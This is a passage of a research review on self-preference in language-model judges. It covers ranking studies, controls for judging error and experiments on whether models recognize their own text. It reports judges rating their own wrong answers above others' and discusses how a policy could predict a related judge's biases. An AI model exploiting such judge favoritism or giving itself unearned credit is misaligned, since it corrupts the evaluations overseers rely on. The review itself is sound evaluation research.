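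Agreement also limits how much of the bias anyone can remove. Mahbub and Feng point out that removing all of it would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct, and a judge without such beliefs would be useless.

They next tested whether the judge favored its own style or its own answer. On questions the judge had answered incorrectly and the rival correctly, each model wrote a defense of the other's answer. The judge then chose between its own answer, explained in the rival's style, and the rival's answer, explained in the judge's style.

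The three stronger models (the two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3) chose the correct option more often when the explanation was their own, while the two weaker models chose it less often. Mahbub and Feng read this as a sign that stronger models recognize their own style and favor it even over their original choice.

Stronger models probably write better explanations, which could be a simpler reason for the results. A strong judge would then see a good argument for the correct option and a weaker one for the incorrect option, while a weak judge would see the reverse. Both outcomes would follow even if style had no influence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length.

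Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in their unlabeled story-element test. They count this against the familiarity view, because a judge's own selection should have been the most familiar one. But Wataoka and colleagues' version of that view is about the perplexity of text, and no judge had written any of the story elements. Self-preference should therefore be absent from this test even if familiar wording causes it.

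The result is stronger evidence against the agreement explanation. Each model had picked the elements it considered most useful for a story, yet it didn't favor them when judging. Agreement may matter more on questions with a right answer, where a judge with a mistaken belief has to reject answers that contradict it.

### Telling a model who it is

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief about authorship by keeping the material the same and changing what the model believes about itself. Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji did this in a long series of experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. Most used a word-association task, in which a model is given two names, such as "GPT" and "Gemini", and assigns one to each item in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

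On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favored itself on 90% of the words when the other name was Claude, and on 98% when it was Gemini. Through the developer API, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to chance. Lehr and colleagues traced the difference to the website's hidden instructions, which identify the model as ChatGPT. Without them, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

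Adding one line that told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT brought the preference back, at 91% and 94%. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it favored GPT over Gemini on only 0.2% of the words. A model told that it was Kingo, an invented model, favored Kingo. Mentioning a name was not enough to produce this effect, since "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model. Asking the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias.

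The effects on practical decisions were smaller. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job applicants who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and also rated security software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. They favored the option associated with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

These experiments show that stated identity can cause a preference, which agrees with the result of the earlier test that swapped the authors' names on summaries. But no model in these experiments graded its own writing or had to work out who wrote an unlabeled text.

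The effect of a label also varies with the judge and with what it is scoring. Among Chae and colleagues' ten judges, six raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labeled as another model's but did not raise them for work labeled as its own. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

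### Ranking medical answers without names

If judges favored their own work mainly because they saw whose it was, hiding the names should remove the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers appeared in random order and without names, and the prompt told the judges not to guess which model wrote each answer.

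The main measure of bias is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is +2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model doesn't score as biased just because it writes well.

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. A small part of this gap arises because a judge that moves its own answer up must push the others down. If every judge does this, the ranks other judges give are a little too low. Correcting for that leaves a gap of about 1.07 positions.

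| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Share of rivals ranked below own answer | Average rank from all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
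| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

Win rates alone would be a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above almost every rival's, but the panel as a whole also ranked it first by a wide margin. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers low, though still higher than the other judges did.

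Ansari and colleagues then showed the judges the authors' names for 200 of the questions. The average bias was 1.15 positions with names and 1.24 without them, which rules out visible names as the main cause. A judge might still silently recognize its own style, despite the instruction not to try.

The researchers suggest that judges respond to shared style, formatting or ways of reasoning. But the same pattern could arise if judges favor answers that agree with their own. A model that recommends a certain drug as the best first treatment will also give high rankings to other answers that recommend it. The researchers did not alter the answers, so their study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

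Several other explanations fit the results poorly. When judges ranked 100 of the questions without scoring criteria, the bias was 1.26, so the criteria were not causing it. The bias did not clearly depend on the medical specialty. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, but judges showed less bias toward their own unusually long answers. In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 at every conversation length tested, and judges showed more bias toward their own unusually long conversations. Length therefore does not explain self-preference in both settings.

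In the same study, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, but those rankings should make up only half of it. If each model gave no extra support to the other model in its family, the average should be only about 0.6, so models probably favored each other's answers nearly as much as their own.

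Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some of these preferences may be medically justified. Each model answered each question only once, and the researchers ran each judging condition only once.

### Why a shallow cause can still make a judge predictable

We learn little about whether a policy can predict a judge's preference by showing that the preference comes from wording rather than recognition. If a teacher gives extra marks for neat handwriting, for example, every student in the class can use that bias even though it is shallow.

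If familiar wording causes the preference, a policy can use its own likelihoods to predict an identical judge, but the advantage may be modest. If the correlations that Zhou and colleagues found also held for ordinary pairs of answers, and both quantities followed a bell curve, always choosing the answer with lower perplexity would correctly predict the judge's choice about 60% to 63% of the time. A sibling of the judge would have to rely on its probabilities being similar to the judge's, and Awuni and colleagues' likelihood measurements across families provide evidence about that similarity.

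A policy can also predict a related judge because the two agree on the answer, which doesn't require recognizing any wording. When they share a mistake, the policy can predict the judge better than a more capable model from outside the family. Suppose the policy and the judge both treat Sydney as the capital of Australia. The policy will correctly predict that "Sydney" scores well, while an outside model that simply picks the correct answer will wrongly predict that "Canberra" wins.

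The judge's belief about who wrote a text is the least useful to a policy trying to predict the judge. When names are visible, any forecaster can read them. When they are hidden, the belief helps only if the judge recognizes whose text it is and the policy anticipates this.

A model predicting a judge's verdict would also need to know whether the judge is ranking answers or scoring them, because a prediction of favoritism can be right for the rankings but wrong for the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own medical answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower, perhaps because it is a strict scorer.

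## How much self-preference remains after controls for quality and judging error

A judge that picks its own answer may be right. If the answer is wrong, the judge may have picked it because it can't solve the problem, and might have accepted the same wrong answer from any other model. In both cases the judge seems to favor itself, even if it neither recognizes its own writing nor prefers its own wording.

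A judge may favor its own answers because they are better, which researchers can check against an outside standard of quality. It may also overrate bad answers regardless of who wrote them. To rule that out, researchers also need to see how the judge treats equally bad answers by other models.

### When the judge's own answer is better

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers: 500 math problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from the MMLU test, and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families served as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Judges could declare a tie, and the researchers also recorded a tie if the verdict reversed when the answers were shown in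 the opposite order.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with a correlation of 0.80 for math, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for code. Better models also chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When exactly one of the two math answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was right 97% of the time. On knowledge and code, the figures for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B were between 81% and 89%.

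The same judges did badly when their own answers were wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B got a math problem wrong and its opponent got it right, Qwen still picked its own answer 86% of the time. The rate was 73% on MMLU and 63% on code.

These results are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs, each with one correct answer, and its own answer is correct in 95 of them. If it picks its own answer in 93 of those 95 pairs and in 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its votes for itself are justified, but it still votes for itself in 80% of the pairs where its answer is wrong.

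The 86% is also less reliable than it looks, because it weights seven opponents equally, no matter how few examples each one supplied. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them. Most of those five are weak models that probably supplied few examples, since they would rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B missed. Against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, it picked its own wrong answer about half the time.

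Judges that solved more math and knowledge problems were also more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with ability. But a strong model gets easy problems right, so its mistakes are probably the ones that are hardest for it to detect. So a strong model may not favor its own answers any more than a weak one does.

### Measuring quality with a panel of judges

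Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* corrects the win rate each judge gives its own answers by subtracting the win rate a three-model panel gives those answers. The panel is usually GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

This correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's. On the same pairs, Llama 3.1 70B gave Qwen's responses 50.0%, and the panel gave them 54.5%. By the panel's standard, Qwen underrated its own responses, though a comparison with Llama alone would suggest that it slightly favored them.

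The researchers checked the panel against human annotators on 100 pairs of Llama responses. The win rates were close, at 66% from the panel and 63% from people, but the two agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The panel's mistakes mostly canceled out here, but they would not if the panel consistently favored one model's style.

Small models had by far the largest biases. When the team tested Qwen 2.5 models against Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5B version had a bias of 41.7 percentage points and the 14B version only 2.1. The team suggests that larger models judge quality more fairly.

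The 0.5B model's score may not reflect any self-preference, though, because the panel controls for the quality of the answers but not for the competence of the judge. A judge that picks winners at random gives itself a 50% win rate. If the panel gives the same responses an 8% win rate, the judge's measured bias is 42 points.

### Comparing wrong answers by different authors

To control for that competence, Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier self-preference studies, including the original summarization experiments and both studies just described, with 16 models on nine datasets.

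They begin by splitting self-preference into two parts. *Earned* self-preference, *E*, is the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer is really better. *Unearned* self-preference, *U*, is its average vote for its own answer when the other one is better. A vote here is a probability between 0 and 1, averaged over both orders of the answers. If *A* is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, its overall bias is:

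$$\text{Bias} = (1-A)\,U - A\,(1-E)$$

The first term is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives its own answer when the other answer is better. The second is withheld credit, the votes it doesn't give its own answer when that answer is better. The two can cancel. For example, suppose a judge's answer is better on 80 of 100 questions, and it gives itself an average vote of 0.9 on those and 0.4 on the other 20. Its unearned credit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, its withheld credit is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and its overall bias is zero. A test for harmful self-preference therefore has to use *U* alone.

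But *U* mixes favoritism with incompetence, because it covers only questions on which the judge has already failed. So Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's bad answer with a stand-in: another model's answer to the same question that also lost to the same opponent. The judge then voted again. The difference between the two votes is the surplus that the judge gives itself:

$$\Delta(x) = s(x,\ \text{own answer},\ \text{opponent}) - s(x,\ \text{stand-in},\ \text{opponent})$$

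Here *s* is the judge's vote for the first answer listed, and *x* is the question. If several stand-ins were available, the researchers averaged over them. They then tested whether the average surplus was above zero.

A judge that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia can appear to favor its own answers when it is mostly repeating a factual error. It might give its own "Sydney" a vote of 0.80 against an opponent's "Canberra", and give another model's "Sydney" 0.75. Only the difference of 0.05 would then be due to the answer being its own.

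Some of their results follow. The stand-in column is the vote for the judge's own answer minus the surplus.

| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for stand-in | Surplus | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 | 107 |
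| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 | 114 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B appears to judge at random. It gave inferior responses half of its vote, whether or not it had written them.

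On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% of its vote, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers. About two-thirds of its apparent self-preference was therefore a general willingness to accept wrong answers. The remaining 19.3 points are a clear surplus for its own answers, ranging from 9.5 to 33.6 points across the seven opponents. Llama 3.3 70B's surplus of 23.3 points is less certain. Its surpluses against individual opponents range from −2.2 to 24.5 points and average about 12, so the overall figure looks too high.

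The control also changes which judges look biased. On code, Qwen2.5-3B voted for its own failed programs about twice as often as Qwen2.5-72B did. But Qwen2.5-3B voted for other models' failed programs about as often as its own, while Qwen2.5-72B favored its own failed programs over other models' by the widest margin of any judge on that task.

### What the 90% figure means

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, Roytburg and colleagues found that judging error accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remaining self-preference was zero or negative in 44% of the tests, and about half of the tests lost statistical significance. The paper's abstract describes the 89.6% as the share that the still-significant tests cover, but its introduction and conclusion both give the meaning used here.

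The 89.6% matches a simple average of the percentage reductions in all the tests except those on summaries. A test with a negative surplus counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so it can offset a test in which much of the bias survived. But capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average only to about 85%.

A bigger problem is that the surplus varies across models and tasks, which the average doesn't show. Small models had almost none on math and code, while the larger Qwen 2.5 models kept a surplus on most tasks. Someone choosing one of those larger models as a judge can't assume that the controls will remove nine-tenths of its self-preference.

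In a plain-language summary, Roytburg and colleagues describe the votes of judges that aren't competent enough as effectively noise. Their evidence is the entropy of each vote, which is highest when the judge is split 50–50. Judges that were undecided about their own bad answers were also undecided about the stand-ins, with a correlation of 0.85. But a 60–40 vote has the same entropy as a 40–60 vote. A judge could switch sides when its own answer appeared without changing the entropy, so the correlation adds little to the comparison of the votes themselves.

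### Objections to the control

The control works only if the stand-in answer is as bad as the answer it replaces. Roytburg and colleagues required both answers to lose to the same opponent, but one could lose narrowly and the other badly.

The choice of stand-ins weakens the most striking result, the negative scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on summaries. The stand-ins for GPT-4 came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The negative scores are good reason to doubt that the original experiments measured favoritism, but they don't show that GPT-4 was biased against itself.

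The same problem could exaggerate the surplus of the strongest judges. Most of the models available to stand in for Qwen2.5-72B are weaker than it is, and they may defend their wrong answers less convincingly. The researchers checked the match in several ways:

- *Overall ability.* A judge's win rate and the average win rate of its stand-ins had a correlation of 0.85 and were roughly equal. This is reassuring about the average, but not about the judges at either end of the range.
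- *The same mistake.* They kept only stand-ins that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over math, code and MMLU, the surplus was then 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B.
- *The closest models.* They used only the two models nearest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus was again 7.9 points, but Qwen2.5-32B's was 3.9 and Llama 3.3 70B's was 2.1. With standard errors of three to four points, only the first of these is distinguishable from zero.
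- *No relatives.* They removed stand-ins from the judge's own family, which changed the average surplus by only 0.3 points.

The researchers conclude that their results hold whichever stand-ins they use. That seems right for the broad finding that most self-preference disappears, but overstated for individual judges.

The same-mistake check is the most informative for the debate over causes. If a judge and another model both name Sydney as Australia's capital and the judge prefers its own answer, agreement about the capital can't explain the preference. The judge must either favor something in its answer's reasoning or wording or recognize the answer as its own, and the check can't distinguish between these explanations.

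Another objection is that some labels may be wrong. For math, code, MMLU and reading comprehension, an answer key or a program test determines which answer is better. For open-ended instructions, translation and truthfulness, the labels come from the same three-model panel that *Beyond the Surface* used, and GPT-5 labeled the summaries. Pairs of panel members had agreement scores (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.60 to 0.68. If a label is wrong, the judge's "unearned" vote for itself may be correct. Labeling mistakes affect both votes in the subtraction, so they should partly cancel, but not if the panel undervalues one particular model's style.

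Finally, as models improve, fewer examples are left for measuring the surplus. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus of 20.0 points on math comes from just 20 examples. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions had 24 to 29 examples each, and their surpluses were 9.4, −2.8 and 12.4 points. Swings like these between neighboring model sizes are expected with samples this small.

### Newer judges and other controls

Most of the judges in those tests are old models. Studies of newer models differ on how much self-preference remains, partly because the studies control for different things.

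On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as unrelated models' failing code. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, about 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude 4.5 models, and close to 1 for several Gemma and Qwen judges. On simple formatting instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

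GPT-5 judged 97% of the test results correctly, so it passed very little failing code from any model. With such a small denominator, its ratio can be large even if it rejected most of its own failing code. The ratio also compares failures on different problems. GPT-5 probably fails where the bug is hardest to find, while a 4B model fails in obvious ways. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but they did not replace each failure with another model's failure on the same test, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers.

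Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, selected pairs of responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, instead of using wrong answers. They counted how often a judge chose its own response in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated response in similar pairs written by two other models.

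Of 20 judges, eight favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses and three did neither. LongCat-Flash chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues' baseline seems unable to remove a judge's general style preferences, though they argue that it removes these too. The baseline counts each pair of outside responses twice, once with each response as the designated one, so it always equals half of the judge's consistent verdicts. If LongCat-Flash favors long answers and also writes them, that preference will raise its score without affecting the baseline.

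Ansari and colleagues tested the most recent models, but their medical rankings control only for answer quality, not judging error.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

If judging errors cause most apparent self-preference, a judge that works through the problem before voting should show less of it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found exactly this. They compared judges that answered immediately, judges that first reasoned step by step, and versions of the same models trained on long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. These are the rates at which judges picked their own wrong answer:

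| Judge and task | No reasoning | Step by step | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, math | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, code | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step condition with their control and called the effect inconsistent. Qwen models sometimes showed more self-preference after reasoning. On math, Qwen2.5-14B's surplus rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.4 to 18.9.

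The paper's tables suggest that reasoning helps more than its conclusion implies. The surplus was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five on MMLU, where Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 23.3 to 9.7. This comparison is rough because the number of examples differs greatly between the two conditions.

The studies' results also differ without the control. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong math answers 19.3% of the time in the first study, but gave them 46.6% of its vote in the second. Different scoring rules may explain some of this gap. If a judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers, the first study records a tie and no self-preference, while the second records half a vote for the judge's own answer.

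Reasoning can help a judge find its own mistake without making it more impartial. A judge that works out that Australia's capital is Canberra will stop voting for "Sydney" whoever wrote it, so it will vote less for both itself and the stand-in. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on formatting instructions, which leave little to work out. The reasoning models in *Beyond the Surface* were not clearly fairer either. One version of Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek-R1's training had a bias of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B.

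### Predicting a judge's mistakes from outside

Some judging errors are easy to forecast without knowing whether the judge wrote either answer. On MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, its vote depended heavily on who had got them right:

| Author of the correct answer | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 19.2% |

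Changing the author of the *correct* answer moved the judge's vote by almost 70 points, while changing the author of the *wrong* answer from the judge itself to another model moved it by about 12. The questions in the two rows differ, so the change of author doesn't explain all of the larger effect. Still, a 1B model probably explains its correct answers badly, and any competent reader could notice that and guess that the judge will reject them.

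Other errors are random. If Qwen2.5-0.5B picks a verdict at random, even an identical copy of it can't predict which one it will pick. When an error comes from a false belief, as in the Sydney example, a policy that shares the belief has an advantage in predicting it, but so does an unrelated model that learned the same misconception from similar training data.

Self-recognition has little left to explain in these tests. If a judge's own answer is the wrong one in 5% of pairs, a surplus of 19.3 points on those pairs adds about one extra vote per hundred pairs overall. The remaining preference could matter more where neither answer is clearly better, as in the pairs Yang and colleagues built, because a slight preference can decide the verdict there.

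A test of inside knowledge should therefore compare the policy with an unrelated model that predicts the judge's verdict, including its mistakes. If the unrelated model only named the better response, the policy could beat it just by predicting the judge's ordinary mistakes.

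## Whether models recognize their own text

Self-recognition could explain the self-preference that remains after researchers control for judging error, but only if models can tell which text is theirs.

Researchers test self-recognition in two ways. They can ask a model whether it wrote a text, which measures *explicit* recognition. They can also check whether the model processes its own text differently from other text, which measures *implicit* recognition. Implicit recognition may matter more for judging, because people normally prompt a judge for a score without mentioning who wrote the text.

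### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, opinion essays and technical explanations. The researchers then showed every text to all ten models and asked each model, in separate prompts, whether it had written the text and which of the ten had.

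When choosing from the list, the models named the right author for 10.9% of the short texts and 10.3% of the long ones. Guessing would give 10%. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a long text, and five ever named themselves for a short one. The models credited GPT and Claude models with 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

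The models' written reasoning helps to explain this pattern. The models treated GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models, and attributed good writing to one of them. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely", but the text came from Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model did.

The models also made mistakes about model names, including their own. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" did not exist yet. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half of the trials. A model that makes such mistakes could find a text familiar and still choose the wrong name.

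The models also did badly on the yes-or-no question, which doesn't require them to name the author. Always answering no would be right 90% of the time, but the models' average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered yes. Gemini answered yes for most of the long texts, and GLM did so for nearly half of all the texts.

These figures partly measure how readily a model claims authorship. Suppose a model answers yes for 5% of its own texts and 1% of other models' texts. Its answers carry some information about authorship, but its accuracy is 89.6%, slightly below the 90% it would get by always answering no. GPT-5 showed this caution, reasoning in one case that it should not claim authorship unless it was certain.

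Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, and they suggest that familiar style is a more plausible cause. They acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to avoid claiming authorship. Their results are good evidence against recognition that a model can report, but they don't rule out implicit recognition.

### Picking the best answer instead of one's own

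An earlier study, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), found a different reason to doubt explicit recognition. It adapted the idea of security questions, such as the name of a first pet. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognize their own answers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

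No model consistently recognized its own text. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own answer over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Both results make sense if the models were picking the answer they considered better. The pattern stayed much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they *preferred*.

A strong model can therefore appear to recognize itself just by recognizing quality. This might explain part of GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy in the 2024 summarization experiments, where it was the strongest of the three models.

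Quality explains only part of this self-recognition, because distinctive habits also make a model's answers easier to recognize, both for the model and for others. With answers limited to 100 words, Llama 3 70B picked its own 67% of the time when they had no obvious giveaways. Its accuracy rose to 80% when its answers began with a preamble, such as a compliment to the user, and to 88% when they contained a refusal.

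### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whose writing the model must distinguish from its own. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), the 8B chat model saw pairs of texts and had to choose the one it had written. It distinguished its own writing from human writing on all four datasets and from other models' writing on three.

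But its own texts were often longer, and it was using length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from other chat models' writing. To tell its writing from a human's, it only has to recognize how chat models in general write.

Length may be a fair clue. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained as a chat assistant, also distinguished the texts but attributed the *longer* ones to someone else. The chat model had apparently learned which kind of text it tends to write. According to *Style, Not Self* (2026), models also use surface clues to identify who wrote a piece of computer code.

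The scoring method also matters. Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama one text at a time and checked whether it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one. A model that rarely answers yes can still score well this way. Llama was right 57.2%, 61.0%, 52.3% and 65.8% of the time on the four datasets, and only the 52.3% result was indistinguishable from chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

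Studies are therefore most likely to find self-recognition when a model compares its own text with a human's, when its own text is better or longer, or when researchers look at the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. Judges usually compare texts by several chat models, often of similar quality, and the evidence for explicit recognition is weakest for such comparisons.

### Information that the model's answers leave out

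A model's internal states can contain information about authorship that its answers do not show. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three 8B models one text at a time and recorded their *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Two of the models are related, because DeepSeek built one from the other, Qwen3 8B.

The researchers used texts with known authors to find each author's 64 main patterns in a model's activations. They assigned a new text to the author whose patterns fitted it best, then altered the model's activations so that its answer matched that assignment. The table shows how often two of the models answered correctly before and after this correction.

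| Model reading the texts | Other author | Own answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Humans | 46.2% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | ChatGPT | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek's version of Qwen3 8B | 46.7% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 45.4% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 72.5% |

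Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a hidden awareness of authorship that is lost when the model turns its activations into words. A more modest reading is that the activations encode the text's style in detail, and the researchers' classifier learned to use that information. Activations from an unrelated model might work just as well. To establish that a model has special access to its own authorship, researchers would need to show that its activations identify its text better than another model's do.

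The information doesn't seem to be stored in one place. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also trained classifiers on activations, and they worked about equally well at almost every layer after the first.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Implicit recognition can also show up in a model's predictions, so detecting it doesn't require a trained classifier. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured *entropy*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) if two tokens each have half. Unlike perplexity, entropy doesn't depend on which token appears next.

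Five chat models from different families answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all the answers and had its lowest entropy on its own. If one model's answers had been easier for every model to predict, all five should have had their lowest entropy on those.

G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text across model sizes, but their comparison by size is less uniform. Models of about 2B parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly more. As size increased, entropy on their own text fell below entropy on other models' text, by 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70B. This difference can still be a large ratio, since entropies of 0.1 and 0.35 nats differ by a factor of 3.5.

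The effect also depends on training. The researchers followed OLMo 3 32B, whose developers release versions from each stage:

- *Base model.* It had no clear gap between its own text and other text.
- *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. The gap appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Elsewhere, the model had *higher* entropy on its own text.
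- *Direct preference optimization*, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The gap appeared in every format.
- *Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.* The gap widened further.

The first two training stages used texts that the model had not generated during that training. A model can therefore develop the effect without being trained on its own output, which surprised the researchers.

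### Recognition or a lack of surprise?

A model may have lower entropy on its own text just because that text rarely surprises it. To test this, G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\cdot\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

Here *H* is the entropy before the new token, Δ*H* is the change after it, and *S* is the token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. When a model samples from its own predictions, *S* equals *H* on average, so the first term averages about zero. Another author's tokens tend to be more surprising, which pushes the entropy up. The constant β was near zero outside chat format but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

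The researchers also shifted the activations that track surprise toward higher surprise. This raised the model's entropy, which is evidence that surprise affects entropy and doesn't just correlate with it.

This form of implicit recognition overlaps with the familiar-wording explanation of self-preference, but one result suggests that it involves more than familiar wording. In the same chat format, the model represented entropy and surprise along almost completely different directions depending on whether the assistant's turns were its own or came from Qwen 2.5 3B. These experiments measured how models read text, not how they score it, so they don't show whether lower entropy leads to a higher rating.

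### Explicit reports seem to work differently

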